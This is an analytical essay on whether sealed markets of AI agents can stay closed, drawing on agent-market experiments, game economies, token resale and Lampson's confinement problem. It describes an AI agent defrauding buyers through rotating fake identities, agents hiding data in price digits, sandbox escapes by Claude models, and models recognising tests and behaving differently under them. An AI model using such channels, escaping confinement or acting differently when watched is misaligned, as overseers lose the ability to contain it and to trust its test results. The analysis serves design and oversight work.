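*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether AI agents would ruin a market by themselves. In the first simulation, five firms sold the same product to 50 consumers for 365 simulated days. Each firm was an AI agent that set its own price and bought its own stock. Consumers bought from the cheapest firm they could see, so the firms had a reason to undercut each other, sometimes by pricing below cost.

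When each consumer could see three firms, the results depended on the model. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of firms went bankrupt, and the survivor charged more than three times the cost of the product. With OpenAI's GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt, and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, none did. Each setting had only three runs, or 15 firms in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Claude and the others is large.

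Karten and colleagues then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. This often helped, but not when consumers could compare all five firms. The better price information made the market less stable, and more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had received the instruction.

The agents caused a collapse without any outside shock, which supports one part of the fear of a spreading crash. But these results are not evidence about whether a collapse would spread, because the bankrupt firms had no real lenders, workers or customers who could be affected.

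The second simulation tested a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones, writing each seller's advertisements in a different style. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. If a dishonest seller's rating fell below 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, the agent replaced that seller with a new identity whose rating started at 0.8.

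| Identities controlled by the dishonest agent | Share of the 12 sellers | Share of revenue they earned | Bids per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | Under 5% | About 10 |
| 9 | 75% | 10–17% | About 6 |

Buyers avoided most of the fraud, since the dishonest three quarters of sellers earned at most 17% of the revenue. But buyers bid about 40% less often, so the fraud reduced trade even when it did not succeed. In a test with six false identities, instructing buyers to compare each advertisement with its price and the seller's rating cut the dishonest agent's share of revenue by about 30%.

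The dishonest agent in this test resembles an Ultima Online subscriber who used several characters to enrich one of them, but it paid no subscription. The researchers limited it to nine active identities. In an open market it could create as many as it could afford, and a new identity's rating of 0.8 would look much better than the 0.4–0.5 to which the dishonest sellers' ratings fell.

### Paying agents to do real work

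*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) came closer to a market with real goods. Its 25 agents, based on five models from different companies, traded work such as coding, data analysis and document editing. The 234 tasks came from benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems.

Agents could not do their own tasks. Each agent had to advertise its tasks, choose among sealed bids, and judge the work it received. It then paid the contractor between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. The market recorded these payments, so other agents could see who tended to pay in full. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest.

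Liu and colleagues set the reward for a contract of ten tasks using this formula:

reward = 10 × 5 × reference cost ÷ success rate

The reference cost is the cost of the computing a standard model uses to attempt one task. Multiplying it by 5 allows for profit, and dividing by the success rate makes difficult tasks pay more. In an invented example, an attempt costs $0.10, half of attempts succeed, and the reward is $10. The winning bid is $4, and the contractor spends $1 on computing. If the agent that advertised the work pays the full bid, it gains $6 before its own computing costs and the contractor gains $3. If it pays the minimum of $2, it gains $8 and the contractor gains $1.

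When agents traded, each completed task was worth 1.58 times as much, after computing costs, as when agents did all their own tasks. But contractors were underpaid for 14% of the work that met an adequate standard, partly because the agents had trouble judging work of middling quality.

Revealing each agent's underlying model had the largest effect of any change the researchers tried. Agents began to trade mostly within their own model family, and neither the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. This complicates the proposal to register every agent's identity. An operator may want to know who owns an agent without showing its trading partners every detail.

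Diagon ran its tasks in isolated sandboxes, and the agents' earnings were only balances in the experiment. But its prices were based on what AI models cost to run, so they reflected a real outside market. If the experiment were repeated after a large fall in the price of computing, the rewards and profits would change.

### The office market that delivered

The AI company Anthropic ran a market experiment that had effects outside the market. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then received a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods and haggled in the company's chat system, and could not consult the employees once trading began.

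Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time but honoured the deals from only one. In that version and one other, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5. Employees found out which version was real only after a survey about the results.

In the real market, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. One agent bought the same model of snowboard that its owner already had. Another agreed to give a colleague a free day with its owner's dog, which would have looked like a one-sided trade in a game's records.

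Three of the markets therefore stayed closed to goods, and the fourth did so until trading had finished. Such a delay gives an operator time to inspect the deals and cancel them before anyone hands over the goods. It would be less practical in a market where agents needed to use their purchases immediately.

The design also limited how much money could leave the market. Anthropic paid each employee $100 by gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. One employee's spending was another's income, so the company's total bill should have stayed at $6,900 however well or badly the agents bargained.

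Individual employees could still lose out. Comparing items that sold in more than one version of the market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku, but employees rated deals by the two models as equally fair. If deals like these had been binding, employees represented by Haiku would have been worse off outside the market without noticing.

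Project Deal shows that agents can trade real goods on people's behalf without human supervision, at least among colleagues with little at stake. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive, and said it did not think people should deploy agents unsupervised in practice.

### From an offline EVE Online to a tradeable token

Google DeepMind plans to use an existing game economy. heise online's *Eve Online: Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment* reported that the company was investing in Fenris Creations (formerly CCP Games), the studio behind EVE Online, and would use a local version of the game, not the servers on which people play.

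*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes research in three stages. It begins with an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a newer game from the same studio, to study how people and agents can coexist. DeepMind would consider bringing agents to the live EVE Online and a related first-person game, EVE Vanguard, only when the agents' capabilities are mature.

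The offline copy should be easy to keep closed. Outsiders would have no use for its currency, because they could not fly the copy's spaceships in the real game. DeepMind is interested in whether agents can learn continuously, remember events over long periods, make plans lasting months, and deal with many other participants. It is not specifically testing an agent market, although trade is a large part of the game.

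A help system in the live game EVE Online already uses DeepMind's Gemini model to advise new players, based on questions and answers from the game's help channel. Information passes between players and the model, but this doesn't make the model a trader.

EVE Frontier is meant to have money that people can trade outside the game. Its operator plans to use Sui, a blockchain (a shared transaction record kept by many computers), and the EVE Frontier white paper confirms that the game will have its own token there. CCP Games' *EVE Frontier to Launch on Layer-1 Blockchain Sui* emphasised that players and other developers would be able to add their own objects and systems.

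*EVE Frontier partners with Mysten Labs to use its Layer-1 blockchain Sui*, a page on the website of the investment firm Raptor Group, describes two currencies. LUX is for use inside the game, while people can exchange the EVE Token for outside value. The token was to stay in a test environment until it met the studio's standards. The studio would not prohibit trades outside the game, and players would be able to create their own currencies. Some details may have changed, since the page refers to a token standard from Ethereum rather than Sui.

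LUX may not stay inside the game either. If players can trade LUX for the token, and the token for dollars, LUX will have a dollar price as well. Once the token is available for trade, players will also need it to buy the more advanced mining equipment, according to EVE Frontier. That wording implies that the token had not yet launched when the white paper was written.

The project has since shrunk. The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026) quoted the studio's confirmation of job cuts in November and its assurance that the game "remains in active development". The blogger asked Google's Gemini model how large the team was and got an answer of 40 to 60 people.

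If the token launches as planned, the second of DeepMind's three stages, EVE Frontier, will be more open than the last, the live EVE Online. EVE Online bans sales of its currency for real money and offers only a one-way official exchange, while EVE Frontier would allow trade in both directions. An agent good at earning tokens in EVE Frontier could make real money for whoever controlled it before DeepMind had judged agents mature enough for EVE Online. DeepMind could avoid this by giving its agents accounts that cannot hold or transfer the token, or by using a version of the game without it. Moufarek and Bolton do not discuss the token.

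### Agents in ordinary markets

Some agents already trade in unsandboxed markets. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers now evaluate AI trading agents in live financial markets. They also describe Project Swap, in which agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. Judged by the participants' own preferences, the outcome scored 0.55, when 0.89 was possible. The agents' imprecise idea of what people wanted accounted for 85% of the shortfall.

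Companies are also building ways for agents to pay. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, in which cryptographically signed "mandates" cover payments that agents initiate. An agent that pays this way spends ordinary money rather than a closed currency, so any boundary would have to consist of limits on what it may buy and how much it may spend.

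Platforms built for agents are moving in the same direction. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In May 2026, Karten and colleagues expected people to soon adapt personal assistants such as OpenClaw to run entire online shops. In July, Liu and colleagues reported that platforms for agents were adding reputation systems and markets for skills. These developments fit the prediction of an unplanned, permeable agent economy better than the proposals for a planned sandbox.

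Chen and colleagues also warn that in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, some bets give a trader a reason to cause the event. For example, if agents use a closed currency to bet on whether a website will go offline tomorrow, an agent with internet access could win by attacking the website, even though nobody can exchange its winnings for dollars. They recommend not offering such bets.

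### What can enter and leave

The table compares the boundaries of these markets. Proposals and plans could still change.

| Market | Status | What can enter | What can leave | Does its money have outside value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's general sandbox economy | Proposal | Users' requests, ordinary money through controlled exchanges | Bookings, robots' actions, possibly money | Yes, if exchange is allowed |
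| Gated sandbox in *Distributional AGI Safety* | Proposal | Data through approved gateways, agents with registered owners | Code, payments and messages that a person has checked | Depends on the payments allowed |
| Market for scientific research | Proposal | Data, funding, laboratory results | Requests for experiments, discoveries, claims on computing power | Yes |
| Magentic Marketplace | Built | AI models, invented customers and businesses | Research results | No |
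| Agent Bazaar | Built | AI models, a set number of identities | Research results, a trained model | No |
| Diagon | Built | AI models, benchmark tasks, computing costs | Completed tasks, research results | No |
| Project Deal, the real market | Completed | Employees' preferences and goods, $100 budgets | Goods, gift cards | Yes |
| Project Deal, the other three markets | Completed | Employees' preferences | Research results | No |
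| Offline EVE Online | First stage of DeepMind's plan | AI agents, the game's software | Research results | No |
| EVE Frontier | In development, second stage | Players, AI agents, objects and systems made by players | Tokens, once people can trade them | Planned |
| Live EVE Online | Running, possible third stage for agents | Players, real money through PLEX | Currency sold on the black market | Officially one-way |

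Even the most closed of these markets uses AI models trained on data from the outside world. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person trading online. An operator can keep out dollars and live web pages, but a model may already have learned how people haggle, make excuses and cheat.

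Information can also leave through the models that agents use. Commercial models such as Gemini and GPT normally run on their developers' servers, so an agent that uses one sends what it can see of the market there whenever it makes a decision. A stricter sandbox would run its models on the operator's own computers. Karten and colleagues trained a fairly small model that can run this way to avoid price wars and recognise dishonest sellers. Using that model elsewhere would still carry what it had learned out of the simulation. That is useful here, but it would be dangerous if a model had learned to deceive buyers.

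## Which causes of leakage apply to AI agents, and what would block them?

Closed game economies leaked for five main reasons. Outsiders wanted what players had, players could transfer it to them, new accounts were cheap, operators could not see the payments, and some operators made money from the trade. The number of these causes that apply to an agent market depends mostly on who owns the agents.

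### If one operator owns every agent

Gold farmers sell game currency to cover living expenses, which AI agents don't have, and an agent need not want money at all. The operator of a test can also own every agent, pay them in credits that buy nothing outside the test, and erase the whole market every week, which Jagex could not have done with RuneScape without losing its customers.

A black market needs a seller who gains from the sale. Magentic Marketplace and Agent Bazaar each have a single owner who can create more credits for free, which explains why nobody is trying to buy credits from them.

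The difference matters much less once agents act for other people. A company can sell its purchasing agent's balance, or tell the agent to lose a negotiation on purpose, even if the agent itself wants nothing. Erasing the market deletes the balances, but not a customer list or a working program that somebody has already copied out.

An agent may also reach outside the sandbox because something there helps with its task. Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But even rare escapes would matter in a market that ran millions of tasks.

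| Cause of leaks in games | One operator owns all agents, and goods are invented | Outside owners, and agents do real work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside demand | Little, apart from the computers themselves | Computing power, data, finished work |
| Transferable value | Only within the experiment | Yes |
| Cheap identities | The operator creates them all | Yes, unless entry is restricted |
| Routes the operator cannot see | Mainly information | Information and outside payments |
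| Operator profits from trade | No commission, but perhaps a wish for good results | Commission, sales of computing power |

### Outside demand and the trade in AI credits

Outsiders already pay for the computing power behind an agent market's currency, though they may not want the currency itself. AI companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Many people want to buy tokens below the official price, or live where the companies don't sell them.

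*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the resulting trade, in which Chinese customers pay services called transfer stations to forward their requests to Anthropic through servers and accounts abroad. A dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for about one yuan, and customers can compare stations by price and reliability in public lists. The resellers advertise openly, although the American companies ban the use of their models in China (Feldman, 2026, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*). An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

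Some resellers get their supply by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credit. Okta's *free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude, which pooled accounts holding bonus credits and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. Other resellers use discounts meant for companies or students, and some buy accounts paid for with stolen cards. Qian could not establish how much of the supply came from stolen cards.

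The closest equivalent to a gold seller is the token broker. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, describes brokers who buy startups' unused AI credits and resell them. A founder forwarded him one offer of access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at 40–50% below list price. AI companies often give startups these credits to build products, much as a game gives players gold to spend in the game.

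Some discounts are far larger. Lenhard had earlier tracked 49 transfer stations for *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026), and the ten cheapest charged 94–98% less than the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $63. (Lenhard converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but a dollar would buy about $53 of usage. The 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar's usage.)

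Okta sells tools against fraudulent sign-ups, and Lenhard is building a business in this field, so both benefit if the problem looks serious. But their figures fit those of other observers. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Google's threat analysts found access to leading models on sale at up to 97% off. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the customer's account, so they have apparently included the expected loss from bans in their prices.

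As with game gold, buyers often can't check what they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three resellers and found evidence that some of their services were not running the advertised model. Qian cites a test in which a resold "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% for the official version.

None of these people were buying the currency of an agent market. Much of the demand comes from high prices and the bans on sales to China, and it wouldn't extend to credits that buy time only on an isolated computer. But if an agent's credits could pay for general computing, brokers and customers for them would already exist. The "stablecredits" proposed for scientific research would have this weakness.

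Letting credits buy only goods and services inside the test would remove most of the outside demand, but agents could no longer use their earnings to pay for outside tools or laboratory time. That restriction is easier to accept in a test than in a market that has to do useful work.

### Transferable value

Game operators hesitated to ban one-sided trades because players give presents to their friends. Agents have much less need to give presents, so the operator of an agent market could refuse every transfer that doesn't settle a registered contract and inconvenience few honest owners. An agent could then pay for an analysis but could not give another agent 1,000 credits for nothing.

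Koster's valuation problem would remain. If one agent pays another 1,000 credits for a worthless report, the records show a sale. Tomašev and colleagues suggest smart contracts, programs that release a payment only when the work meets set conditions. An AI judge would assess work too complicated for a simple program. These checks could catch a blank report, but not a decent one sold at 50 times the usual price, unless the operator also limited prices. The judge would use computing power and make mistakes, and agents might try to manipulate it.

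An operator could also bind credits to the owner whose agent earned them, as Blizzard binds many World of Warcraft rewards to one character. Players got around this by selling the whole account. Sellers of AI access keep the account and rent out its use, which is more convenient. Qian describes resellers who divide one $200 subscription among several customers, each with an hourly quota.

Similarly, an agent owner with bound credits could take an order from an outsider, have the agent buy the work inside the market, and deliver the result for dollars. Credits would leave the owner's account only to pay for real work. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop finished work from leaving the market, which is tolerable in a test but would defeat the market's purpose in regular use.

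### Cheap identities

An agent is even easier to multiply than a game account, because a copy costs almost nothing until it runs. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a verified legal owner, which would let the operator treat a thousand copies as one participant. However, people also sell identities, so one person could still register copies under several owners.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that account sellers can respond with AI-generated documents, or with recruiters who travel to lower-income countries to find people willing to pass the check in person. The evidence for the recruiters comes from informal conversations and desk research, but there is a documented precedent. Iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes, sold for under $30.

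Automated sign-ups are cheaper still. Okta counted more than 105,000 attempts to create accounts at one AI video company over about three years, from only 251 internet addresses. It recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a physical device, and says it has not seen one used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this product, and fraudsters may not have bothered with passkeys while most services accept something easier. Okta also acknowledges that passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

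The operator of a test market can more simply admit a few dozen organisations by contract and fix the number of agents each may run. This would largely solve the problem, but it would exclude small firms and strangers, including the dishonest ones whose behaviour the operator may most need to study.

Operators could also require deposits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a stake before accepting important tasks and lose it if an overseer finds they acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a breach earns an owner $50 and the operator catches one breach in ten. The deposit must then exceed $500 to make breaches unprofitable on average. With 1,000 agents, owners would have half a million dollars tied up, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one.

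Since some false identities will get through any check, a limit on each agent is a weak defence. Suppose 1,000 agents can each pass 10 credits an hour to outsiders, at one cent per credit. By the capacity formula used earlier for RuneScape, they can leak:

1,000 agents × 10 credits × 24 hours × $0.01 = $2,400 per day

With 10,000 agents, the leak rises to $24,000, even though no agent has exceeded its own limit. A limit on all agents combined is safer. If the operator lets only 1,000 credits an hour leave the market, at most $240 a day can leak, however many agents there are.

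However, honest owners share this allowance with dishonest ones, and one owner could use up the hour's allowance in the first minute. The operator would therefore also have to give each owner a share, which again requires telling owners apart. But a false identity would now affect only who gets the $240, not how much leaves the market.

### Routes the operator cannot see

The operator of an agent market can see far more than Jagex could. It can keep every message between agents. If it also runs the models, it can put a copy of an agent in the same situation to see whether it repeats a strange trade. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof record of agents' actions and decisions, so that investigators can trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents. They also suggest searching the records for circular trades and for supposedly independent sellers that fix prices.

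These records still would not include payments made outside the market. Two companies can agree by telephone that one's agent will overpay the other's, and settle the difference in dollars. An operator that searches for odd trades would then face the same problem as a game company looking for gold farmers, because many of the flagged agents will be innocent if offenders are rare. Agents also make odd trades by mistake, as when one in Project Deal bought its owner a second identical snowboard.

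Complete records also create a privacy risk, because they would contain companies' budgets and the highest prices their agents were willing to pay. The operator would have to protect the records from theft and from its own staff.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Agents could still pass on information even if the operator blocked every improper payment. A payment moves credits from one balance to another, and the operator can refuse to record it. Passing on information only copies it, so no balance changes, and the agent can hide the message in a permitted action.

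Computer scientists have known about this difficulty for more than 50 years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to keep that program from passing the data to anyone except the customer. Lampson pointed out that the customer would usually see no sign of a leak, whereas bad results would be evidence that a program had done its job badly.

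He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- **Storage:** The program writes the data somewhere that its owner can read later, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels:** The program has to send its owner some information, and hides more in it. For example, the owner needs a copy of the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount charged.
- **Covert channels:** The program uses something that nobody designed for communication. It might vary how hard it works the computer, while another program watches the computer speed up and slow down.

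Barring the program from calling any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered such total isolation "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program could use as a signal. The customer would work out the bill in advance from published prices, and the computer would hold the program to a set pace, even if that meant slowing it down. If this was too expensive, the customer could accept some leakage and limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

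Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a computer could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones would slow it down unreasonably. One idea was to give each program its own clock that depended only on that program's activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell the time outside the system.

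An agent market is harder to confine than Lampson's single program because it can't work without bids, prices and purchases, which are legitimate channels. Lampson also required a confined program to remember nothing from one run to the next. An operator could erase agents' memories after each session, but then couldn't study how agents build reputations or make plans that last for months.

Agents also hire one another. Under Lampson's rules, any program that a confined program calls must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The boundary must therefore cover every agent and tool that a confined agent can use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing the market into sections, so that an agent that runs code could reach one with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This would leave fewer routes to watch but would delay honest work that needs both kinds of agent.

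An invented example shows how much information prices could carry. Suppose the operator publishes every offer in real time, and 1,000 agents each make one offer a minute. If the last digit of the price hardly affects the deal, an agent can choose it freely, and a choice among ten digits carries about 3.3 bits. In a day, the agents could send:

1,000 agents × 1,440 offers × 3.3 bits ≈ 4.8 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes

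This capacity is roughly enough to carry the text of a 100,000-word novel. The operator could remove almost all of it by publishing only a daily average price for each product, but outsiders could not then follow the market closely or react to it. That may be acceptable during a test.

Limits on capacity protect money better than they protect information. At one cent each, 1,000 leaked credits are worth $10, but a short message can be worth far more than a long one. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in the last digits of 78 prices. It is safest to keep information this valuable out of the sandbox, for example by giving agents invented customer records instead of real ones. The operator would then learn less about how agents handle real data.

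Data from AI systems also seems to have buyers. A transfer station can store every request and answer that passes through it, and several Chinese developers say selling these logs is the real source of profit. Qian could not verify how common this is or who buys the logs, but collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin do circulate online. Developers can use such data to train other models, so an agent market's records could be worth money even if its currency were not.

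### Operators who profit from tolerating trade

Some players suspected game companies of being lenient with gold farmers because each banned farmer bought a new account. The operator of a commercial agent market would have a similar motive to tolerate sham contracts if it charged commission, since it would earn as much from a sham contract as from a real one.

AI companies currently seem to have an incentive to stop resale, because resellers often use up free credits or share a flat-price subscription that costs far less than the same use would at per-token rates. Anthropic has responded with country blocks, checks on phone numbers and payment cards, and identity checks.

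Still, companies keep supplying the resellers because they want new customers. According to Okta, Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers $25,000 to $100,000. Okta considers some fraudulent registration inevitable when companies offer free trials. Stricter checks would reduce it but also turn away some honest customers.

The operator of a research sandbox may earn no commission, but it might hope to launch the market commercially later. Finding a leak would delay the launch, so the operator has a reason not to look hard for one. Tomašev and colleagues propose independent, certified overseers with the authority to intervene. These overseers would cost money, slow down the work and need access to confidential records. If the operator chose and paid them, they might also share its interest in a favourable result.

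Competition could weaken the controls too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that thorough safety checks may make an agent slower and more expensive than its less careful rivals. Markets presumably face the same pressure, since agents' owners may prefer one with fewer checks. The researchers suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but customers would have to value the certificates enough to pay for them.

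Even a tax meant to protect the market could give the operator a reason to tolerate leaks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage spam and very rapid haggling. At a tenth of a credit per message, a million messages would cost 100,000 credits, or $1,000 if a credit is worth one cent. If the operator kept this money, it would profit from a busy market even when some of the activity came from leaks. It could instead delete the credits, which would make the tax a drain like those in Ultima Online. Honest agents that make many small trades would still pay the most.

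## When do results from a sealed market justify opening it?

Suppose the operator of a sealed agent market has seen no theft, crash or leak in six months and now wants to let companies use it for real purchases. The argument for opening has three premises:

1. The seal held, so the test really was separate from the outside.
2. The agents behaved inside the market as they would have behaved outside it.
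3. The test covered the conditions that opening will create.

A tighter seal makes it more likely that the test was isolated, but it also excludes the outside conditions the test needs to cover.

Even if all three premises are true, a record without thefts only puts an upper limit on the theft rate. If n trades produce no theft, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p). After 10,000 trades without theft, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 thefts a day in an open market with a million daily trades.

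The closest precedents are the test servers of online games, which are separate copies of a game's world where players try out changes before release. The operator later deletes the money in these copies.

### A test server that leaked

On 15 April 2024, ZeniMax Online Studios opened a new version of its fantasy game The Elder Scrolls Online on a public test server. Staff soon found that characters saved there were affecting the live North American server (ZOS_Kevin, 2024, *Temporarily taking down the PTS & the PC NA Live Server*). ZeniMax had given testers ready-made characters with plenty of money. A player, HatchetHaro, wrote in *What REALLY happened to the servers (so people stop asking)* that these characters arrived in the live game with billions in gold. Money that is harmless in a sealed market can therefore make a leak much worse, because the operator has had no reason to keep it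 scarce.

The fault lasted about half an hour, according to a player in the discussion started by soulreaper1213 (2024), *Locking Individual Accounts vs An Entire Rollback*, but repairing it took ten days. ZeniMax shut down the test and live servers, locked the accounts of players who had logged in to the test server, and restored their live characters to their state that morning. One of these players had only wanted to look at some new houses. ZeniMax promised to remove all "ill-gotten gains" from the economy, but players said that gold sellers had already moved their gains to other accounts.

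This leak came from an operator's mistake, and AI developers have made similar ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a configuration error connected the company's models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation without access to it. Anthropic's first search of the records missed one case.

An operator should therefore test the seal separately from the agents. It could plant fake leaks, such as overpriced sales or coded messages, and count how many its monitors find. If they find 90 out of 100 planted leaks and also discover 18 real ones, a rough estimate of the real total is:

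18 ÷ 0.90 = 20 leaks

The true number is probably higher, because an operator can only plant the kinds of leak it has thought of. The operator should also give test credits a format that the live system rejects, so that connecting the wrong database doesn't turn them into real money.

### A market where everything costs 100 ISK

EVE Online's public test server, Singularity, starts from a copy of the live game's database, which the operator renews every few months. Before players can log in, staff remove all the starbases so players can't use the copy to find rivals' bases and attack them in the live game. CCP's *Test Servers* explains that staff also put basic minerals in every moon, so nobody can use the copy for prospecting. An agent market that copied real companies' budgets and suppliers would need similar editing, and each edit would make the test less realistic.

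The two databases stay separate after the copy, so nothing a player earns on Singularity reaches the live game. Similarly, World of Warcraft players can copy a live character to a test realm (Blizzard, *Copy a Character to the WoW PTR or Beta Client*). But they can't bring anything back, and their progress disappears after testing, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question; PTR and Retail*.

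EVE Online's operator forbids players to sell test-server items for ISK, the game's currency, on the live server. The rule appears in CCP Habakuk's list in *Test Server Rules*. Players had reason to buy some of these items, even though they would soon vanish, because they were useful during the test. For example, players who wanted to try a ship with certain rare modules used to need a copy of their own or a seller who had one. EN24's *Deadspace Items to be seeded in Sisi* (2018) reports that the operator then decided to sell these modules on the test market for 100 ISK each, which left little reason to pay another player for them.

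CCP Habakuk writes in *Singularity* that the main purpose of the Singularity test server is to provide an environment "as close as possible" to the live game. Its market, however, is very different from the live one, because every item is plentiful and costs 100 ISK. *Welcome to the Test Server/Singularity*, a guide for testers, advises anyone short of money to buy goods at that price and sell them to players who have offered more. Prices on Singularity are therefore almost useless for judging what goods are worth in the live game.

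The rules remove other parts of the live economy. Players may not buy in bulk, continue their political conflicts from the live game, or attack anyone without consent outside one designated area. In the live game, wars destroy ships that players then have to replace, so a test without wars can't show how a war would affect prices.

Staff introduced these restrictions because incidents increased as more people used Singularity, and dealing with them took staff away from testing, according to CCP Oneiromancer in *Singularity 'The Rules They Are A-Changin'*. Staff wanted the server to resemble the live game more closely, but they also wanted testers to work in peace. Players who break the rules can now lose their live accounts as well, so order on the test server depends partly on how much players value those accounts.

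In June 2025, CCP was preparing a single global market for PLEX, its tradeable game time, and gave testers PLEX to trade over a weekend. The trial exposed faults in the trading system. In the replies to CCP's *Mass Test on Singularity*, one tester reported that PLEX bought with a corporation's money could arrive at a distant station where the buyer might be unable to dock, and another found that the selling window skipped the highest offer. Other players objected that a global market would end the profits from buying cheaply in one region and selling in another. The trial could not show how large that effect would be, because the testers were trading PLEX that CCP had given them.

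### How people behave when nothing lasts

The best evidence on how players treat a temporary world comes from an 11-week test of ArcheAge, a Korean role-playing game, after which the operator deleted every character. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 275 million records from 81,174 players in the test.

The share of their wealth that players spent each week levelled off in the fourth week and may have fallen slightly towards the end, although the researchers had expected players to spend their money before it disappeared. Players did stop investing in the future. On the last day, they were much less likely to complete quests or gain levels. They also made more items than usual, apparently because a failed attempt no longer mattered.

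Murders, meaning attacks on characters of the player's own race, became more common relative to permitted fights in the last third of the test. But only 334 players, about 0.4% of the total, committed one in the last two weeks. Among players who quit early, killing other players was one of the actions that increased most on their last day, but it ranked only 48th among those who stayed until the end.

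The study did not compare this world with a similar one that was going to last, so it can't show how the prospect of deletion affected the whole test. Players had also been through three earlier tests. Still, the fall in investment should worry the operator of an agent market, because building a good reputation is also an investment.

Suppose a seller earns $2 from each honest deal, but can earn $10 by cheating once, after which nobody will buy from it. Cheating earns more than honesty once fewer than five deals remain, including the current one. A test with a known end will therefore contain some cheating that a permanent market might not. An operator can reduce this effect by ending the test at random. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, an average of 100 rounds remain, including the current one, however long the test has already run.

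Another option is to let agents keep their reputations when the market opens. But this would give test accounts a value outside the test, and people might start buying them.

### Agents that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

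The 96% figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the extent to which behaviour stays the same either way. A market operator needs to know about invariance, which it could measure by running the same negotiations with and without obvious signs of a test. If agents cheated in 2% of the obvious tests and 5% of the realistic ones (invented figures), the obvious tests would miss more than half of the cheating. A very capable model might recognise both versions, so even the 5% could be too low.

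In Anthropic's Project Deal, only one of four parallel markets led to real exchanges. Operators could use a similar design to discourage cheating. If agents can't tell which of several identical markets will lead to real exchanges, they can't safely assume that cheating will have no consequences. The system would no longer be completely sealed, but the operator could limit the value of the real deals.

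Agents can also mistake real situations for tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that real people were part of a simulation. Agents might therefore keep treating a market as a test after it has opened. The researchers recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model appears to think the test is simulated. Fraud in a sealed market is therefore a strong reason to keep it closed, but an absence of fraud is a weaker reason to open it.

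### What opening adds

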